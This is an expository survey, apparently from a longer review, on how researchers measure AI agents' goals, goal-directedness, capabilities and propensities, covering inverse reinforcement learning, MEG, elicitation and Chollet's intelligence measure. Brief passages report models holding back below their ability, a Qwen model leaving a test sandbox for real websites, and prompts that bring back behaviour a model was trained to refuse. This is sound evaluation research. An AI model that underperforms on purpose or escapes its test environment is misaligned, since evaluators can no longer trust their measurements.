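Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, the result switches back and forth depending on whether that number is odd or even. But POWER also measures an agent's position rather than its skill. A novice and a grandmaster who take over the same side of a chess game have the same POWER, because it depends on how well a perfect player would do from there.

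This can give odd results, as Turner and colleagues recognize. You would choose the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

### Adding the agent's own skill

Measuring skill requires replacing the perfect policy with the agent's own. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also by Turner, includes a version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would adopt for each reward function. The novice and the grandmaster would then score differently, but their scores would still depend on the distribution of rewards.

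Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar measure by Heitzig and Potham, called *individual power*. For each goal on a list, it takes the probability that a person would reach that goal if they pursued it. It then raises each probability to a power ζ, adds the results and takes the logarithm. Whoever uses the measure has to choose both the list and ζ. Suppose one person is certain to reach either of two goals they pursue but can't reach two others, while another person has a 50% chance of reaching any of the four. They tie if ζ is 1, and the more reliable person scores higher if ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be greater than 1 because they think reliability should count for more.

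Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose a measure of general capability intended to avoid listing goals. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the amount of information that an agent's actual choices carry about later states, averaged over the states it visits. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, agents that reasoned in writing before each move had an effective empowerment of 0.29 bits, compared with 0.09 for those that did not, and they also earned more reward.

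On imitation websites, effective empowerment rose with reward in three of the four types of task, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no clear relationship in the fourth, online shopping, and Song and colleagues suggest that those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. A small Qwen model had surprisingly high empowerment on the imitation of Reddit because it left the test for real websites in 40% of its attempts. In a customer service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

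These correlations are evidence that effective empowerment tracks success on the tasks people chose for the tests. The theoretical link to capability is narrower because it assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, which is another way of weighting goals.

Song and colleagues give agents a variety of goals to make them behave in different ways, but do not use the goals to calculate the score. The variety matters because if an agent had a single goal and always took the best step towards it, anyone who knew the current state could predict its next action and would learn nothing new about the future from seeing it. The agent's effective empowerment would therefore be zero, however good it was at reaching its goal.

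## Why behaviour alone does not separate competence from ends

Every score described so far requires a known goal, a list of goals or a reward. When an agent's goal is unknown, the obvious approach is to infer it from the agent's behaviour and then measure how well the agent pursues it, as Yudkowsky suggested for optimization power. Computer scientists call the first step *inverse reinforcement learning* because it searches for a reward that explains given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward.

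To judge people's competence from their behaviour, we need to know their goals, but to infer their goals from that behaviour, we need to know how competent they are. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to catch it but left home too late, or may never have wanted to catch it.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem exact. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π that results:

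$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always some planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

Suppose a chess player named Erin loses every game, and in every position she makes the one move that leads most reliably to defeat. Here are three explanations:

| What Erin wants | How she chooses moves | Her competence |
|---|---|---|
| To lose | Takes the move with the most reward | Perfect |
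| To win | Takes the move with the least reward | As low as possible |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the reward | Nothing to measure it against |

All three explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games cannot show which is correct. If Erin wants to win, she resembles the reward-reversing twin, and someone who ignored the minus sign would call her an expert under that explanation too.

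Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by *regret*, the reward a person could have earned minus the reward they did earn. Erin's regret is zero if she wants to lose and as large as possible if she wants to win. It is also zero if she wants nothing, because no other moves would have earned her more, so a player with no goal has the same regret as one who pursues a goal perfectly.

Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that Erin wants to win and is bad at chess. On this explanation her mistakes must be systematic, because a beginner who moved at random would occasionally beat another beginner. People do make systematic mistakes, and a planner can include any pattern of them.

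This ambiguity is worse than the more familiar ones. The arbitrary scale of the rewards does no harm, and if we know that an agent is perfectly rational, we can settle other doubts about its reward by watching it in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Erin would do in every situation. They also use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an assistant does to try to help Erin, some reward function that fits her behavior gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

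### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Occam's razor seems like a natural way to choose between pairs of planner and reward that fit the same behaviour, since a preference for simplicity also gives a reason to favour some search methods over others despite the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask which pair has the shortest description.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Erin's moves is 10,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that explain her moves must together reproduce them, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. Two pairs are only a few bits longer than 10,000 bits. In the first, the planner makes these moves whatever the reward. In the second, the reward is 1 for making exactly these moves and 0 for any others, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. Both pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation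 can be, but neither shows what Erin wants or how competent she is.

A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it must also specify how much each mistake hurts her play. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of those people's preferences would have to say how large the effect was for each person, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their behavior does not settle these questions. Opinions about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people in the same culture, and a person's opinion can change after they hear an argument, so an explanation of Erin's play contains information about whoever is explaining it.

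Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture, but their second argument doesn't depend on it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the description. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, an explanation with the opposite goal would be nearly as simple. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Erin is trying to win and doing it very badly or trying to lose and doing it very well.

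Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. As with reference machines, one could rig the language to make the right explanation the shortest, but only if one already knew that explanation. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help either, because the simplest reward gives every outcome the same value, which amounts to wanting nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if the measure of complexity includes the program's running time.

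### Assuming some rationality

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The observer cannot derive them from observation alone.

One such assumption is that people are perfectly rational, which implies that Erin wants to lose. But this assumption treats everyone as perfectly competent, so it is useless for comparing people's competence.

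A more common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which allows for random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more reliably. This allows different levels of competence, but it still implies that Erin wants to lose. If we also allow β to be negative, her behaviour again fits wanting to win and wanting to lose equally well.

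Boltzmann rationality also fits some agents badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. Knowing that the learner's average performance approaches the best possible isn't generally enough, because a learner can achieve this without showing which of the inferior options it prefers. The error in the inferred rewards can be limited by assuming that the learner is Boltzmann-rational. But to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, a learner would already need to know the exact value of every option, which it doesn't.

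Even if we know how rational someone is, their behaviour can have several explanations. A person who avoids the dentist may care little about the future, dislike the treatment, or doubt that it works. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, behaviour cannot determine a person's discount rate, rewards and beliefs together. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even if we know the discount rate and how the environment works, adding a reward for entering a state and an offsetting penalty for leaving it does not change what the agent does.

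Current systems for inferring goals also rely on such assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and destination from its route. The model learns from a simulator that supplies the right answers, and it chooses from six kinds of activity and 24 places. According to the paper, strongly irrational routes would break the link between behaviour and intention.

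### What could break the tie

Suppose Erin is a program, and we know her designers rewarded her for winning. We could conclude that she wants to win and that the training failed, but only if we assume that a program adopts the goal its designers rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea about people, which treats their apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environments where their ancestors lived. They reject its premise that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

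Erin telling us that she wants to win would not be enough to show that she does, because what she says is also part of her behavior, and someone who wanted to lose convincingly might say the same thing. To believe her, we have to assume that she knows what she wants and is trying to tell the truth, which is itself an assumption about her ends. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

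Watching an agent in new situations can settle some questions about its goals. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. He can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that he does hold them. We could find out which by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only if we assume that she acts to get what she wants when she knows the facts. If she might be doing the opposite, the new evidence fits both goals as well as the old evidence did.

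Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran into this difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked the model to reach a marked square on a grid, one step at a time. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in every trial. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Training may have given the model a preference for keys, or its only goal may have been to reach the square and it wrongly treated the key as useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with either explanation.

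An agent's behaviour in a new situation can be hard to interpret even when we know its goal and assume that it is competent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two models of the treatments' effects that both fit all the existing data. For the new patients, the treatments' average results are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. We can't tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses. If it picks a treatment that turns out badly, the reason may be a false belief rather than a different goal.

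We could also look inside the agent. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she called when those chances were good or bad. This would reveal her goal without our having to watch more hands. But we would have to know that the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. For a human brain or a neural network, working out what the internal states represent is a large part of the problem.

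Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this. They trained a small network to read the layout of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, then checked whether the model's moves made sense on this recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid. However, the model's moves matched the best route about 87% of the time on the real grid and 82.5% on the recovered map, so the map must have missed some of the model's information about the grid. Altering the model's internal activity also did not reliably change its moves.

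Arghal and colleagues' method helps to separate false beliefs from bad choices, but they calculated the best moves by assuming that the model wanted to reach the marked square. A model that wanted to avoid the square would also need to represent the square's location.

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Most observers would say that Erin wants to win because most people who sit down to play chess do. They are choosing between explanations of her behaviour by making an assumption about her ends. That assumption is probably good for chess players, but there is less reason to trust it for an AI system with an unfamiliar history.

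### Agents and devices

Some researchers ask how goal-directed a system is instead of exactly what its goal is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is better described as an agent pursuing a goal than as a device reacting to its surroundings. They give the two descriptions equal odds at the start, then compare how well each predicts what the system does:

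$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent}) + P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{device})}$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four balloons. In the agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons but sometimes makes a wrong move. In the device description, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the test favoured the agent description.

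In another test, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The odds still favored an agent by almost 100,000 to one, because a simple device would probably not have reached it at all. A clumsy agent can therefore get a probability close to 1 of being an agent. That probability measures how strong the evidence is that the system has one of the listed goals, not how skillfully it pursues that goal or how much it cares about it.

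### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal description with pure chance. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function *U*:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

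The formula sums over the agent's decisions. For each decision *D*, π_β(*D*) is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with utility function *U* would make the same choice given the same observations, and |*D*| is the number of options. The formula uses the β that best predicts the agent's choices.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives it an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which has an average log score of −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each direction scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69.

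A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because β can be negative. Erin likewise gets the highest possible MEG both for wanting to win and for wanting to lose. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance, but the sign would only show whether Erin wins, not whether she wants to.

MEG doesn't separate strength of pursuit from skill either. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has a β of 0.69. If they are worth 2 and −2, its β is 0.35. Its choices are the same in both cases, so the mouse may be hungry with a poor sense of smell, or not very hungry with a good one. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to give the same score whichever values one uses.

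The score also depends on which goals are considered. If they include goals about the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, since its goal could have been to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which outcomes the goal can be about. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such choices are never neutral. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system.

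### Separating effort from ability

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) complains that tests of what AI systems tend to do often confuse tendency with capability when some situations are harder than others. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to avoid this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved using its full abilities:

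$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Random towers average 15 centimeters. If a model could average 17 by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages only 16.5, its score is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best.

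Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's full ability by testing each part of a task separately. For instance, they asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, then used its typical errors to simulate how well it should do at building towers. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, using three, four or five blocks and running each version 30 times.

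Every model took fewer measurements per block when it was building something than when measuring was its only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores, though they too appeared to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities predicted.

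This score comes closest to measuring strength of pursuit apart from skill, but it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals with all its ability.

The estimate of full ability also assumes that the models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model held back equally on both, its simulated performance would match its actual performance, and it would score 1.

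## Capability as what a system would do if it tried

Everitt and colleagues' estimate of a model's full ability assumes that the model can do better than it usually does. Philosophers have long explained claims about what someone can do with a conditional. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something when they would do it if they chose to, and later philosophers mostly preferred "if they tried". A good swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim, because she would swim if she tried.

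The philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they hold that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried.

They illustrate the difficulties with the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. A mistake in a badly lit room is weak evidence against him, because he still has the skill when he can't see well. Even a perfect record would not prove he has it if he had seen every vase before and memorized its label, or if he was sorting by condition and the forgeries happened to be shabbier.

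The clause about trying is meant to exclude cases like the last two. In full, a model can do X if, under some *background conditions*, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing each word from the probabilities that the network calculates. Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts this division and adds details that a tester should report, such as the tools available to the model and how much text it may produce.

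### What counts as trying

Trying, in this sense, requires no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin propose to test for it by changing the question. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer, right or wrong, should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34".

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would give the same answer for 24 + 34. It was following the instruction rather than adding, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

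Real tests have had the same problem. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that most of this success came from a few shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. BERT did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

A tester should choose which changes to make based on how people will use the model. Kevin has no general ability to spot forgeries, but he can do the job for an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorized.

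The test can go wrong when a model fails systematically. Suppose a model answers every addition problem with a number exactly one too high. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it counts as trying to add. Because its answers are always wrong, Harding and Sharadin's procedure would imply that it cannot add, although it could hardly be so consistent without working out the sum.

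Harding and Sharadin could reply that "finding the sum and adding one" explains these answers better, so the tester should discard them. But then the tester has no attempts left to judge. The tester also has to determine whether the model is making a mistake or avoiding the right answer on purpose, which is the problem of unknown goals again. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior alone may not settle what a model is trying to do, and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside it.

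### Why failures prove little

The definition requires only that *some* background conditions lead to reliable success. Reliable success under one set of conditions therefore shows that a model has an ability, but failure with one prompt doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because it might succeed with another. This is why AI researchers work on *elicitation*, the search for conditions under which a model performs best.

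Harding and Sharadin's conditional helps explain how elicitation methods differ. Putting solved examples in a prompt works partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting the task.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer, mostly changes what the model attempts. After this training, a model may refuse to write hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin think it usually keeps the ability, because a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training can bring the behavior back. (A gap can also open in the other direction, if a model knows the right answer to a moral question but doesn't act on it.)

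Failure with one plain prompt is very weak evidence that a model cannot do something. But a failure that looks like a lack of resources can be a genuine inability. *The Shared Word* (2026) describes a test on Dutch word puzzles in which OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol sometimes ran out of their allowed text before giving an answer. By then, they had mostly been returning to the same few candidate answers and were no longer making meaningful progress.

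Nobody can try every prompt, so a claim that a model can't do something always depends on how hard someone has looked and which methods are allowed. A prompt that contains the answer would make any model look capable, but the clause about trying excludes this case because the model is only copying. Further training is harder to judge because, with enough of it, a network can learn something quite new. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat the result as a different model. If very little training is enough, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the computing power needed could indicate how difficult an ability is to elicit.

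Comparisons between models raise the same issue. Giving every model the same prompt can put some at a disadvantage, because wording that works well for one may confuse another. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the best conditions for each model, which fits their definition. But a tester who spends a week on one model's prompts and an hour on another's could mistake the effect of the extra effort for a difference in ability.

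### An agent that cannot try

The standard objection to conditional accounts of ability is that someone may be unable to try. In a 1968 example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man is offered a bowl of red candy but has a pathological aversion to it. If he tried to take a piece, he would succeed. But he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

An AI equivalent would be a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that the training has removed the ability, which is a problem for their account. They are also unsure whether the conditional is clearly true or false here, because their notion of "trying" is so minimal.

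Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that Mandelkern and others proposed in 2017. A person can do X if some action is practically available to them, perhaps different from X, and they would do X if they tried that action. This also covers a good dancer who dances badly whenever she thinks about dancing, since she can dance well by trying to do something else. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

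The amendment mostly moves the difficulty to the word "available". Suppose the man with the aversion doesn't know that he has it. He could sensibly decide to take some candy, so the action might seem available to him, but he would still be unable to take it. A stricter definition of "available" could give the right result, but it would have to specify what the man is able to do, which the conditional was supposed to explain. Using probability has another drawback for AI, because a model that rarely attempts something would count as less able to do it. The conditional was meant to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do.

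In practice, it may be enough to specify who can change what. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. Similarly, if no prompt can make a model produce hate speech, people who can only prompt it cannot get any, but someone who can retrain it perhaps could.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

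A program that picks words at random could produce any correct answer with enough luck, so a single success doesn't show an ability. But requiring success every time would be too strict, since even excellent archers sometimes miss.

The choice of standard can make a large difference. A model might answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it has to answer five slightly different wordings of each question correctly.

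A drop of this size could have different causes. A model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would get five in a row right 86% of the time. This model can answer all the questions but occasionally slips. Another model might answer most questions perfectly but regularly fail a few when the wording changes, which looks more like a missing ability. A tester can tell the two apart by checking whether the failures cluster on the same questions.

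Success seems to be more fragile on harder questions. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a model called Jev answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the ones it got right in other presentations, eight in all. With ten options, it lost 16% to 20% of its initial successes on easy questions and at least half on hard ones, which a score from one presentation would not have shown.

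But a model's consistency doesn't always match its ability. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples in which the model Qwen3-8B answered a problem wrongly but responded very consistently when the problem changed slightly, and others in which it was right but its responses varied a lot.

How reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the use. A model that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is valuable to a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, but one that gets one prescription in a hundred wrong may be useless to a pharmacist. For harmful abilities, as Harding and Sharadin note, even one success may be a concern. So two people can agree on everything a model did and what it was trying to do, and still disagree about whether it "can" do the task.

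### Ability without a ceiling, tendencies with a middle

Psychologists often model the chance of success on a test question with a curve that rises with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the curve rises. The chance of success always rises with ability, and it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If *a* is 1, it is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above.

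In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that this curve does not suit a *propensity*, something a system tends to do, because both too much and too little can cause failure. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, $15. A reckless agent goes for the $500 and a very cautious one takes the $10, so an agent needs moderate risk aversion to choose correctly.

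Their model gives each question a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and multiplies two curves together:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \quad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

The first curve lowers the chance of success when the agent has too little of the trait, and the second lowers it when the agent has too much. Dividing by σ(*a*′*r*)² makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope *a*′ makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow, which keeps the chance at either limit close to 50%.

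In the money example, the limits are −3 and 1, and positive numbers mean risk aversion. The table uses a slope of *a* = 1. In the last column, the upper limit is infinite, so only recklessness causes failure.

| Risk aversion | Both limits | Lower limit only |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4% | 12% |
| −3 | 54% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 3 | 4% | Over 99% |

Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the usual one for ability. A capability is then a special case of a propensity, one that a system cannot have too much of.

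Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions with the help of AI and used GPT-4.1 to estimate each question's limits. They tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The other ten came from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs).

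Each model answered with instructions that pushed it towards one of seven levels of the trait, from −3 to +3, and also without them. The measured propensity usually followed the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, though in only four of the twelve for introversion. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.79.

These instructions may have changed more than a tendency. One of them told the model to prefer the safer option unless the risky one was worth far more on average. A model that then took the certain $10 was following that instruction, but the test counted its choice as a failure because it rewarded the highest average payout. The instructions had arguably given the model a different goal, which it pursued competently.

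They also trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The program first used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and they then added ratings for the propensities. They scored its predictions by the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5.

On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the text provided, adding all four propensities raised the average prediction score from 0.673 to 0.693 for models instructed to be neutral. On six benchmarks not specifically about propensities, adding three of the propensities made no significant difference when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, the score rose by 0.019 on average, with increases for ten of the twelve models. The gain is small but probably real. It shows that describing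 what a question demands of a model's tendencies helps to predict success, but it does not show that each model has a fixed level of each trait.

### Is more ever worse?

Whether more of a capability is never worse depends on what counts as success as well as on the trait itself. Suppose a tester secretly counts wrong answers to arithmetic questions as successes. The chance of success becomes 1 − σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), which falls as ability rises. If the tester tells the model about the new scoring rule, ability helps again, because a model that can work out the right answer can always avoid giving it.

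Similarly, more skill at persuasion helps if the goal is to change as many minds as possible. But if the goal is to leave people exactly as confident as the evidence justifies, a model that always persuades as hard as it can will make them too confident, and a less persuasive one may do better. A skilled persuader who understood this goal and tried to achieve it could hold back. The problem is the tendency to persuade too much, since the ability to persuade is still useful when people are not confident enough.

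Even whether a system can be too cautious depends on its goal. If a self-driving car only has to avoid accidents, more caution is never worse, and the car does best by staying in the garage. If it also has to deliver its passengers on time, an intermediate level of caution works best. A related capability is being able to drive as cautiously as the situation requires. A car with more of this ability would do at least as well under either goal, provided it knew which one applied.

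The rule therefore marks a real difference between traits that a system can adjust to suit its goal and traits that stay the same whatever the goal is. Persuasion and caution can each take either form. One way to tell the two forms apart is to give the system a different goal and see whether its behavior changes to match. If more of a trait is never worse under a single goal, that may reflect only the choice of goal. Dominance, where more of the trait is never worse under any of a large set of goals and is better under some, is much stronger evidence of a capability.

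In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to 28 propensities, including personality traits, the need for power, altruism, and values such as tradition. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with a stated goal that determines the right answer. In an example from their instructions on cooperativeness, a colleague asks to swap computing shifts, which would slow the agent's work by 5% and cost it a small bonus. The agent should refuse because its goal is to maximize its own efficiency and bonuses. If the goal were to help the whole team finish sooner, agreeing might be right.

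Romero and colleagues also designed each question in the collection to catch either agents that cooperate too much or agents that cooperate too little, but not both. On a question that tests for too much cooperation, an agent never does worse by being less cooperative. An ideal middle level appears only when a tester combines the two kinds of question, and where it lies depends on which questions the tester includes.

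Romero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 independently judge which levels of a trait would lead to the right answer. Its range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%. They acknowledge that this checks only consistency, because nobody has established the correct ranges. They have not yet used the collection to measure any AI system.

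A capability can harm the person who has it when other people know about it. A poker player famous for winning may have nobody willing to play her for money, and listeners may distrust someone known for talking people into things. Holding back does not help either of them much, because people are reacting to what the player or persuader could do.

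## Learning efficiency and the common factor in test scores

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A chess program may play well because it learned the game quickly or because its programmers built in everything it needed, and Chollet thinks only the quick learner shows much intelligence. His definition is one of two well-known attempts to measure general ability without naming a particular goal. The other looks for what scores on many different tests have in common.

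### Chollet's formula

Chollet's measure applies to a stated *scope*, a set of tasks. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

For each task *T*, θ is the level of skill the learner has to reach and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of practice *C* that gets the learner to that level and weights each by its probability, so a learner that often fails scores lower.

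The fraction measures efficiency. *P* is priors, the share of a good solution that the learner has before it starts. *E* is experience, the relevant new information it receives during practice, as a fraction of the same solution. *G* is the *generalization difficulty*, which increases as the test differs more from the practice.

Suppose a learner has to label numbers as true or false, and in practice it sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". If the test then includes −0.1, and the right answer is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that remembers both examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. *G* is the share of a good solution that is still missing when one has the simplest rule that fits the practice, together with whatever the learner knew at the start. (Chollet's wording describes *G* as the share that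 these explain, but his formula gives the share they don't.)

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 100 of those bits and receives 300 in practice, so *P* is 0.1 and *E* is 0.3. If *G* is 0.4, the fraction is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. Another learner starts with 500 bits and also receives 300. It already knows some of what the test requires beyond practice, so *G* is only 0.2, and the fraction is 0.2/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. Both learners end up playing equally well, but the first is four times as efficient.

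Chollet acknowledges that ω is subjective. For a measure of human-like intelligence, he would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for all intelligence because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized. For example, people are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

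The formula also assumes that the learner is trying to become good at the task, and Chollet does not attempt to explain why. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that learning efficiency is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

### The ARC tests

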